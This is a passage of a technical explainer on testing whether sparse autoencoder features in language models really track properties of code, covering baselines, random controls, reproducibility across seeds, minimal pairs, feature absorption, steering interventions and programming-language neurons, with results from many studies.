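A feature can pass a test on fresh programs and still track something simpler than its name suggests. Suppose 80% of the `)` tokens in a sample close a function call. The rule "fire at every `)`" does no parsing, yet it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. A feature named "closes a function call" has to beat that rule, and the fairest test scores it only on `)` tokens.

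A claim that a feature tracks program structure needs a comparison with a classifier that uses only surface cues in the text, such as the current token, the few tokens before it and the indentation. The classifier should have the same training programs and the same prefix as the model. If it scores as well as the feature, the feature may still be real, but its score is not evidence that the model has computed anything about the program's structure.

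Bondielli and colleagues add a control for memorised words, in which they give each word a random part of speech, keep it the same wherever the word occurs, and retrain the probe. A probe that relied only on recognising words would learn the random labels just as well as the real ones. They conclude that memorising words does not explain their results. The same control would work for code, with variable names and keywords in place of words.

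### Comparison with a probe

A probe trained on the raw activations shows how well a simple classifier can predict the property without an SAE. If the probe does well and the best feature does badly, the information is present but no single feature captures it. If both do badly, the model may not represent the property at that position, or may represent it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

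Kantamneni and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They compared probes trained on SAE features with five methods that used raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average performance. Including them also did not help on average when data was scarce or unbalanced. Compared directly with SAE probes, logistic regression on raw activations did better with noisy labels and often on examples unlike the training data.

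These SAE probes combined 16 or 128 features, so a single feature would probably have done worse. The project also shows how much the conclusions depend on the baselines. Two of its researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, first published a blog post with a positive answer, but reversed it after further work showed that ordinary logistic regression did as well even in the case studies that had excited them most.

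Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also found that SAE probes did worse than linear probes, in their case at detecting harmful requests. In the comments on their post, Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. This seems right for checking a feature's name, since a feature can do worse than a probe and still be named correctly. But if its recall is much lower than the probe's, the feature is an incomplete detector of the property.

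Makelov and colleagues suggest an even simpler comparison, which needs no trained classifier. It averages the activations over examples with the property and subtracts the average over all examples. The resulting direction is built from the labels and shows what one well-chosen direction can achieve.

### Random directions and untrained models

A held-out test filters out high scores that came from chance in the sample, but a random direction may still pass it by luck. Any random direction in a trained model's activation space will overlap slightly with the directions that carry real information, and the best of many thousands may overlap enough to score well on new data too.

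In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. They froze the features' directions in one version and the encoder weights, which determine when each feature fires, in another. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly. They then looked for the single feature that best identified a concept, with programming languages among the test topics. In one setting, an SAE with frozen directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and an SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Automatic descriptions of the features also scored nearly as well for the third version (0.88) as for the trained SAE (0.90).

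A feature for code should score higher than the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size, found with the same search. A single random direction is too easy a baseline, because the feature was picked from thousands for its high score.

One can also randomise the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open research models, and on copies with random weights. Feature descriptions often scored similarly for both, especially in larger models. But features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

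Even a random network gives `return` a different vector from `import`, and an SAE can find that difference, so a `return` feature is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about Python. A feature that separates a `)` that ends a call from one that ends a parameter list is better evidence, because the token is the same in both cases. Running the same search on a randomised copy of the model shows how much of the score is due to training.

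### Does the feature appear in a second SAE?

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired their features so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE.

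Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Their measure is the average similarity of the matched pairs, ignoring sign:

consistency = (1/M) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here M is the number of features, and dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the directions of the i-th matched pair. The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers appear to, because an average doesn't show how the similarities are distributed. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features could pass a threshold of 0.7.

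Common benchmarks do not show whether features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens.

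A useful test for a feature that seems to track a property of code is to repeat the search in a second SAE, trained from a different seed, and score the best feature found there on the same fresh programs. If the score is similar, the property is easy to find from either seed, even if the two features' directions differ somewhat. If the score is much lower, the original feature may still fire reliably on the property, since Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared features had good descriptions, but it would be wrong to call it the model's own unit for that property. The second SAE may have to be trained specially, because according to Paulo and Belrose every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence.

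### Minimal pairs

Buggy programs differ from correct ones in many ways, such as length, age and subject, and a feature can score well by tracking any of them. Minimal pairs remove most of these differences, since only one small edit separates the two programs. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature is more active on the version with the property. Ties count as half, so a feature that fires at random, or always with the same strength, scores 0.5.

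The edit itself can still give the answer away. If every pair changes `s = 0` to `s = ""`, as in `total`, a feature that responds to empty strings would pass them all. The solution is to add programs in which the same edit has the opposite effect. A function that joins a list of words should start with an empty string, and starting with 0 is the mistake:

| Starting value | Adds up integers | Joins strings |
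|---|---|---|
| `s = ""` | type error | no error |
| `s = 0` | no error | type error |

A feature for type errors should be active at the end of the addition in the two cells with errors and inactive in the other two. An "empty string" feature would be active across the top row, and an "integer list" feature down the left column. Neither the starting value nor the type of the list is enough alone to determine whether a cell has a type error.

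Minimal pairs are laborious to write, so there may be only a few dozen. That is enough to test a feature chosen in advance, but not to search for one. If 425,984 unrelated features each had an even chance of getting any given pair right, each would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting 20 out of 20, and the expected number of perfect scores would be about 0.4. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence for a feature found by searching the same 20 pairs.

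### Why a feature misses cases it should catch

Low recall sometimes comes from absorption, in which a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one. Suppose the model represents "closing bracket" and "end of a `print` call" by perpendicular directions b and p, each of length 1. At a bracket that ends a `print` call, the activation contains b + p. An SAE can represent this with two active features, one for b and one for p. It can also give the `print` feature the direction of b + p and leave the bracket feature inactive. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one active feature instead of two, and the L1 penalty, which adds up the feature activations, falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a bracket feature that does not fire on brackets that end `print` calls.

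Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this first in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's latent for the broader feature stopped firing when both were present. Code has many such hierarchies. For example, every `return` statement is a statement, and every integer literal is an expression.

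They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is silent on "short". There, a feature for the word "short" fires instead and supplies the missing information about the first letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They measure it as:

absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases the probe classifies correctly

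A case counts as absorbed if the probe detects the letter, none of the expected features fire, and one other feature with a similar direction carries the information. This definition probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several other features each carry part of the information.

For code, a simpler first check is to list the labelled tokens that the probe catches and the feature misses, and group them by text and syntax. If most of the misses follow `print`, absorption is a likely explanation. If they are scattered, the feature may just be a poor detector.

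Low recall can also mean the property is split among several features. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l", and they treat a property as split when adding another feature to a small probe raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Bondielli and colleagues found that groups of features represent parts of speech better than single features do. They measure a group's coverage, the share of labelled tokens on which at least one member fires. Adding a feature never lowers coverage, even if it adds many false alarms, so a group also needs a precision score.

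The SAE's sparsity also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model in which 11 known features were active on average, then trained an SAE that could use only 5. It mixed features that tend to occur together, and its reconstruction error was 2.73. An SAE with the correct features and the same limit had a higher error, 4.88, so training favored the incorrect features. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. In such an SAE, a "Python" feature might also contain a negative amount of "Java" because the two rarely occur together.

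Researchers can check for this with public collections such as Gemma Scope, which includes SAEs of different sparsity for the same layer. In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found that sparser SAEs tended to have features with high precision and low recall, and denser ones the reverse. The best balance was at roughly 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Those ranges may not carry over to code, so it is worth repeating the search at several levels of sparsity before concluding that a property has no feature. Each additional SAE adds thousands of candidate features, which the correction for multiple comparisons has to include.

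## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature can match a parser's labels on every token and still have no effect on the code the model writes. Precision and recall measure only how closely the feature's activations match those labels. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change its activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

### How a perfect detector can have no effect

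Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder weights and writes to it along its decoder direction. Comparing activations with labels tests only what the feature reads, and later layers may not use what it writes.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a toy example in which an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly. It also implies that raising only the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change. A bracket feature could likewise predict the output without affecting it if the model stores the bracket count in two places and later layers read only the copy that the feature doesn't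 track.

They then ablated (switched off) single features in four models. The tasks included factual recall and arithmetic but not code. A probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 17% to 35% of cases. The model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, predicted it correctly in 91% to 97%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

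*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which mainly track the text, from "output features", which promote recognisable tokens. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Boosting it moderately had no visible effect, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". Few features scored high in both roles. Input features were most common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, so the best layer for detecting a property may be a poor one for changing it. However, the output score is based only on the next token. A feature for code structure might affect which earlier tokens the model attends to, and Liu and Deng point out that such a role need not show up as a preference for any token.

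### Four ways to intervene

Let x be the activation vector at a token, d the feature's direction and a its activation there. The last column uses the made-up closing-bracket feature from earlier, whose activation was 4.8:

| Intervention | Formula | Effect at that bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction, with α = 3 | x′ = x + αd | adds 3d |
| Clamping the feature to v = 10 | x′ = x + (v − a)d | adds 5.2d |
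| Ablating the feature on one run | x′ = x − ad | subtracts 4.8d |
| Removing the direction from the weights | W′ = W − d̂d̂ᵀW | leaves no layer able to write along d |

Ablation is the same as clamping to zero, so it does nothing at a token where the feature is inactive. At such a token, adding still contributes 3d and clamping contributes the full 10d. Templeton and colleagues set the clamp value v to a multiple of the highest activation they had seen for the feature, such as 5 or 10 times. Mean ablation clamps the feature to a reference average instead of zero.

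The first three formulas keep the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Arad and colleagues instead decode the changed activations and use the result in place of x, which omits that part. When the SAE misses a third of the variance, the omission alone could change the program, so the unsteered comparison should also use the SAE's reconstruction.

In the last row, W is any matrix that writes into the residual stream, and d̂ is d scaled to length 1. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method, called weight orthogonalisation, on features for correct code. It is much broader than ablation because it affects every token, including the prompt, and removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with d. If a "Python" feature has an activation of 6.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the bracket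 feature, this method removes the 0.61 that the Python feature contributes along d̂.

Adding and clamping show whether a direction can change the output, but the change may be in places where the feature would never be active on its own. Ablation tests more directly whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. If ablation has no effect, the model may still use the property, because another feature or the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct may carry the same information.

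### Checking the new program

The tools that labelled the input can also check the output. If researchers boost a "type error" feature while a model completes the function `total`, they can parse the completion, run mypy on it and run its tests, then compare the results with those for an unsteered completion of the same prompt.

For most properties, the steered program should still parse and pass its tests. A feature for bugs is an exception, because successful steering should produce a program that fails. That program should still parse, and it should contain the right kind of mistake, such as adding a string to an integer for a type-error feature. A missing bracket would also make the tests fail, so a failure alone would not show that steering had caused a type error.

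Vasson and colleagues define two scores for this. Let R be 1 if a program has the property and 0 if it doesn't, with R₀ for the unsteered program and R_ref for the benchmark's own solution:

sufficiency = P(R after adding = 1, given R_ref = 1 and R₀ = 0)

necessity = P(R after removal = 0, given R_ref = 1 and R₀ = 1)

Neither score shows whether the new program works. A model that produces an empty file after removal gets a perfect necessity score, because an empty file has no properties at all. The results therefore have to be read together:

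| Targeted property | Parsing and tests | Random controls | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Still pass | Rarely do the same | The direction can control the property |
| Changes | Fail more often | Rarely do the same | The direction affects the property, but also does damage |
| Changes | Fail more often | Do the same | General damage |
| Unchanged | Still pass | Have no effect either | The feature may only detect the property, or the change was too small |
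| Unchanged | Fail more often | Rarely do the same | The direction matters for something other than its name |

When Vasson and colleagues counted only changes that left the tests passing, their features had no clear advantage over random controls.

Leaving out programs that no longer parse can hide how often steering breaks programs. If 90 of 100 programs no longer parse after steering and the property changes in 8 of the other 10, the rate is 80% among programs that parse but only 8% overall.

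### Controls

The simplest control is a random direction of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. A feature can easily have a larger effect than this control, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. Random features from the same SAE are a harder test. Vasson and colleagues use several from the same layer and report the range of their effects, which shows how large an effect an arbitrary feature can have.

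For ablation, the control feature should also be active at the same token, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Liu and Deng tested features whose weights pointed to a clear group of tokens. They paired each one with a control that had no such group but was active at the same position and matched in size. Ablating the tested feature changed the expected token's score more than ablating its control in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the tested features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

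Steering a control feature at the same α does not always make the comparison fair. Tahimic and Cheng steered features in layers 16 and 25 but used a single control feature from layer 1, at the same α. Activation vectors are usually smaller in early layers, so the same α changes them proportionally more, and the effects pass through more layers. A single control also doesn't show how much the effects of random features vary.

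A test also has to include programs that the model got right without steering. Tahimic and Cheng found that steering fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of correct ones. At those rates, steering helps overall only if the model gets at least 3.6 programs wrong for every one it gets right. If the model samples tokens at random, some correct programs would turn out wrong on a second attempt even without steering, so the unsteered model needs repeated runs too. Tahimic and Cheng avoided this by always taking the most likely token.

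The steering strength should be chosen on separate data, because trying 20 strengths and reporting the best one inflates the result in the same way as searching many features. Tahimic and Cheng used 50% of their problems to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and strengths, and 40% for the final analysis. The random controls should get the same search, since a strength tuned for the chosen feature may work poorly for them. The best strength also depends on what the search maximises. When Vasson and colleagues required programs to stay correct, it was usually zero.

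### Why strong steering breaks any program

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which steering changes each token's score by a fixed amount per unit of strength. If p(z) is the original probability of token z and g(z) is that amount, the new probability is:

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αg(z)) / Σ p(y)e^(αg(y))

The sum runs over all tokens y. A token's probability rises with α as long as its g is above the current probability-weighted average of g. That average rises as tokens with higher g become more probable, so most tokens gain probability at first and then lose it, while only those with the highest g keep gaining.

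Suppose the model has written `s =` in `total`, and researchers steer towards strings. With made-up values of g, the probabilities would be:

| Strength α | `0` (g = 0) | `""` (g = 1) | `str` (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The empty string is most likely at a moderate strength. If the strength is high enough, `str` becomes the most likely token at every later position as well, even where the grammar requires a bracket, and the output becomes `str str str`. The best strength also depends on the context, so a single value will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models.

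In a real model, the layers after the point of steering rescale the vector to a standard size before using it, so a very large αd leaves little of the other information stored at that token. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a related explanation, that large shifts push activations outside the region they occupied in training, where later layers decode them unreliably. Neither explanation depends on what the feature represents. In Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, a strength of 287 ruined the output even for the unrelated control feature.

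Programs also tolerate fewer mistakes than prose. If steering adds a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token, about 37% of 100-token programs would have none.

### A test on insecure code

The clearest comparison of detection and control in code used probes and attention heads, not SAE features. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, several of which work in parallel in each layer. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by the model, covering five types of vulnerability and labelled with the static analyser CodeQL.

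Probes on the residual stream, averaged over each program's tokens, distinguished safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy at the best layer for each type. Yan and Yao also trained a probe on each head and ranked the heads by accuracy. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 256 heads, one at a time, and measured how this changed the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one.

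The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation between −0.072 and 0.023, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, depending on the vulnerability, so testing only the 50 best detectors would have missed it every time. Testing only the top 256 heads may have weakened the correlation, since it leaves out the heads whose probes did worst.

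Next, they steered the model by adding the average difference between safe and vulnerable code, either at the heads with the best probes or at those with the largest effects. Each cell gives the percentage of new programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable, then the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged correct:

| Vulnerability | No steering | Best probes | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the allowed folder) | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
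| Cross-site scripting (running a user's text as web-page code) | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection (running user input as code) | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
| Certificate validation (failing to check a server's identity) | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (loading data that can run code) | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

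Steering the heads with the largest effects produced fewer vulnerable programs in all five rows, but often reduced correctness. Yan and Yao's combined score multiplies the share of programs that are correct by the share not flagged as vulnerable. By that score, the heads with the best probes did better in three of the five rows. The methods were also not matched for steering strength, because each used the setting with the best combined score on the evaluation questions. There were only 51 to 70 of these questions per type.

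They reduced the trade-off by adding a second direction, for correct code, at its own set of heads. For unsafe deserialisation, this left no programs flagged and 94.1% correct. When they chose the settings on separate data, the method still improved the combined score for four of the five types. On the three types that came with unit tests, correctness moved in the same direction whether measured by the tests or by GPT-4.1. A single direction for "safe and correct" did worse, and above a strength of 3 the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not code. A security check alone can count such failures as successes, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities.

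We can't draw conclusions about any particular SAE feature from these results, because a head can write along many directions and setting it to zero removes them all. But choosing an "insecure code" feature by how well it matches CodeQL's labels has the same weakness as choosing heads by probe accuracy. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering either.

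Gradients can help shortlist features before intervention, since they can estimate the effects of many features without a separate run for each. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, features chosen this way had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, in every model and task. The estimate is accurate only for fairly small changes. At five times a feature's highest activation, it was off by more than half for most features. A large effect may also be damage to the model's output, so the shortlisted features still need a real intervention, with a parser and tests to check the resulting programs.

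## Features for programming-language identity

A file's extension usually gives its programming language, so language seems to be the easiest property to label. However, the extension describes the whole file, and a single line may be valid in several languages. For example, `x = 1` is valid in Python, Ruby, JavaScript and Lua.

### When the language becomes certain

Mündler and colleagues' prefix languages offer a more exact label. For each token, list the languages in which some continuation would turn the text so far into a valid program. This is how the list shrinks for a short Python file, with those four languages as the candidates:

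| Text so far | Languages still possible |
|---|---|
| `x = 1` | Python, Ruby, JavaScript, Lua |
| then `def` on the next line | Python, Ruby, JavaScript, Lua |
| `def f` | Python, Ruby |
| `def f(a):` | Python, Ruby |
| `def f(a):` and a line break | Python |

JavaScript and Lua remain possible after the word `def` because both allow a variable with that name. Ruby remains possible even after the colon in `def f(a):`, since `def f(a):ok end` is a legal Ruby method that returns the symbol `:ok`. The languages that remain possible also depend on which candidates are included. TypeScript's grammar accepts nearly all JavaScript, so adding TypeScript would leave most JavaScript files ambiguous to the last line.

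A programmer can often guess which language a file is in before the grammar rules out the alternatives. After `import numpy`, the file could still be JavaScript, because the line could continue with `from "numpy"`, but few programmers would expect that. A model can make the same kind of guess, so a "Python" feature that is active at `x = 1` may reflect how common Python is in the training data. If the feature is inactive there, scoring it against the file's label counts a miss, even though no parser could identify the language from that text alone. It therefore makes sense to report recall separately for tokens where only one language is still possible, and to treat earlier activity as a prediction.

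### Language, keywords or kind of document

A feature that is active throughout Python files might track the language, its keywords and punctuation, or the kind of document Python tends to appear in, such as a tutorial. Three tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | If it tracks the language | If it tracks keywords and punctuation | If it tracks the kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program in Python and JavaScript, read at shared tokens such as `return` | Active only in Python | Same in both | Same in both |
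| A Python file without its comments | Little change | Little change | Often weaker |
| A Python snippet inside a JavaScript string | Active throughout the snippet | Active at tokens such as `def` | Little change |

Programs for the first test already exist. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 581 code snippets, each available in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. The versions share their structure and variable names, and usually their comments. Sharing names removes a cue to the language, since Python programmers tend to write `max_value` and JavaScript programmers `maxValue`. Replacing names with random strings also removes this cue. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) did this in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, keeping only the programs that still passed their tests.

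Comments contain licence notices, project names and ordinary English, which can identify a document without any parsing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early study of single neurons, found one that was active on `return` only in Go code, and noted that many code neurons were inactive inside comments. If a feature is inactive in a comment, that counts as a miss when the label is "this file is in Go", but not when the label is "this text is Go code".

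A file in one language can quote code in another. In the JavaScript line `const code = "def f(a): return a"`, a JavaScript parser treats the quoted text as a string, but a Python parser would read it as a function definition. A feature could reasonably track either the language of the file or the language of the quoted code, so its name should specify which.

### What SAE benchmarks measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included programming-language identification in *SAEBench*, which has become the standard set of tests for SAEs. They take source files from GitHub and skip the first 150 characters of each, as a rough way to avoid licence notices. They cut the remaining text to 128 tokens and average each feature's activation over it. For each language, they pick the one, two or five features whose averages differ most between that language and the others, and train a classifier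 on them. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

Averaging activations over tokens hides whether a feature responds to a language or only to one of its keywords. A feature that activates at 12.8 on a single `def` and at zero on the other 127 tokens has an average of 0.1. A feature that activates at 0.1 on every token has the same average, so the classifier cannot distinguish them.

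The headline score also mixes programming languages with other subjects, because it averages 35 tasks from five datasets that include people's professions, product reviews, natural languages and news topics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and got an average accuracy of 72.2% with one feature and 85.2% with five. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues report 65% for probes on individual coordinates of the residual stream at that layer. Single features therefore carry some information about these concepts, but the average doesn't show how well any single feature identifies Python.

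Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with five random seeds and concluded that two single-feature scores must differ by about 3.5 percentage points before the difference is reliable. He found a newer version of the benchmark more dependable. It uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, three of which involve identifying whether a text is C, Python or HTML. The same SAE averaged 76.3% across all 113 tasks with one feature and 80.0% with five. Any score for a language feature also needs to be compared with the score from a random dictionary.

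Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of how a code feature's name and score can both mislead. GPT-4o described the feature as responding to mathematical or programming notation, yet the feature separated categories of news articles with an AUROC of about 0.99. The researchers classed this result as spurious because the feature was sorting the texts by length. A test of a language feature should therefore cut every example to the same number of tokens to remove that cue.

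### Neurons for one language

Neuron studies go further, because they remove the supposed language units and measure what happens. Kargaran and colleagues studied CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with up to 50,000 files in each of 11 languages, plus English Wikipedia. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language on which it was active, then scaled these shares to add up to 1. If p_z is the scaled share for language z, the neuron's score is the entropy:

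H = −Σ p_z log p_z

Low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 60% of Python tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other 11 languages has an entropy of 0.80, while one equally active in all 12 has an entropy of 2.48.

They set equal numbers of low-entropy neurons to zero for each language, starting at about 400, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in every language. In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons usually hurt that language most, and the gap grew as they removed more. The gap was much smaller for Java and C#, however, and they concluded that the method could not isolate neurons for either. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly separate neurons.

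Java and C# were among the languages whose programs had representations most similar to those of their translations. A neuron that represents something the two languages share would be useful in both, and the same could be true of an SAE feature. A test of a "Java" feature needs C# among its negative examples, because a test against only Python and HTML would be too easy.

Most of the neurons selected for a language were in the first five layers, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model finalizes its next-token prediction. A search in a single middle layer could miss both the early-layer neurons and those selected for only one language.

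Yin and colleagues tried the entropy method on Llama 3.1 8B and got poor results. Removing its "Java" neurons slightly improved the model's Java programs, and removing its "Python" neurons did more harm to JavaScript than to Python. They proposed a score that combines the neuron's activation a with the gradient of the model's prediction loss ℒ:

score(neuron, language) = average of |a| × |∂ℒ/∂a| over programs in that language

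To count as specific to a language, a neuron had to score at least 1.5 times as high there as in any other language, and to be in the top 1% overall. They set these neurons to zero and had the model write programs in five languages. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed the tests:

| Neurons removed from Llama 3.1 8B | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
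|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 315 for Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| 315 at random | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| 1,008 at random | 36.0 | 51.2 | 45.7 | 27.4 | 36.6 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| 4,656 at random | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |

Removing 315 "Go" neurons, 0.023% of the total, nearly eliminated working Go programs and had little effect on Python or Java. The "Python" neurons are much less specific, because removing them reduced working JavaScript programs by almost as large a share as working Python programs. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same procedure cut the share of working Python programs from 76.8% to 43.9% and barely changed JavaScript (98.2% to 97.0%). But removing the same number of random neurons from Qwen cut the Python share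 to 54.9%, about two-thirds as large a drop.

The two studies appear to disagree about Java, since removing Yin and colleagues' Java neurons harmed performance on Java far more than on any other language they tested. But they did not test C#, so a neuron that serves both Java and C# would look specific to Java in their experiment but not in Kargaran and colleagues'. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a model that fails to write a working Java program can still predict most tokens of a Java file.

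Failed tests also don't show what went wrong. After losing its Go neurons, the model might write Python, write Go with syntax errors, or write valid Go that gives wrong answers. Running a Go parser on the failed programs would separate these cases. Only the first two would suggest that the neurons had much to do with Go itself.

### How the search and the prompt change the result

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small group of attention heads and whole MLP blocks controls which language a model writes. They tested five open code models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, along with versions trained to follow instructions, and compared Python with Rust, C# and PHP.

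Their main prompts show a short function and end with a comment naming the language, so the next token has to start a function in that language. They chose a set of tokens that typically start or mark code in each language, such as `fn` for Rust and `def` for Python, and defined the model's preference as:

Δ = P(target-language tokens) − P(Python tokens)

Δ is typically about +0.8 after a Rust comment and −0.8 after a Python comment, a separation of 1.6. On pairs of naturally occurring programs, the separation fell to about 0.01. These programs ended at arbitrary points, where neither set of tokens was likely to come next, so both probabilities were close to zero. The drop therefore does not mean that the models could no longer distinguish the languages. The 1.6 separation measures how firmly a model follows a language comment when it has to choose between the two languages. When instructions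 such as "Write a function that adds two numbers" named no language, 12 of 15 model–language combinations favoured Python, mostly only slightly.

They ranked components by how much the preference for the target language fell when each component's output was replaced with its average. They kept the top 12 or 40, copied activations from the target-language prompt into the Python prompt, and looked for a small subset that produced most of the effect. Each result had to beat 30 random sets of the same size, after correction for multiple tests. With 12 components, one of the 15 model-language combinations passed and shifted the preference towards the target language. With 40 components, six did. Only CodeLlama with Rust passed both times. A paper that reported only one of these settings could have concluded that language preference is almost never localised or that it often is, depending on the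 setting.

The selected components controlled the output less often. Copying them reversed the preference in 2 of 45 cases, both in versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Steering made a target-language token the most likely next token in 9 of 45 cases, but 4 of those needed steering so strong that the output tended to deteriorate. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, strong steering towards C# also put C# syntax into answers to unrelated prompts.

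Kumar and colleagues also removed components one at a time from the set they used to steer CodeLlama towards Rust. No removal changed how accurately the model followed explicit requests for Rust. They suggest that no single component is a bottleneck because so many cues identify the language. Their other results fit this explanation, but the components are coarse. One MLP block contains thousands of neurons and contributes to many SAE features, so a more compact mechanism could also go undetected.

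### Claims about one "Python feature"

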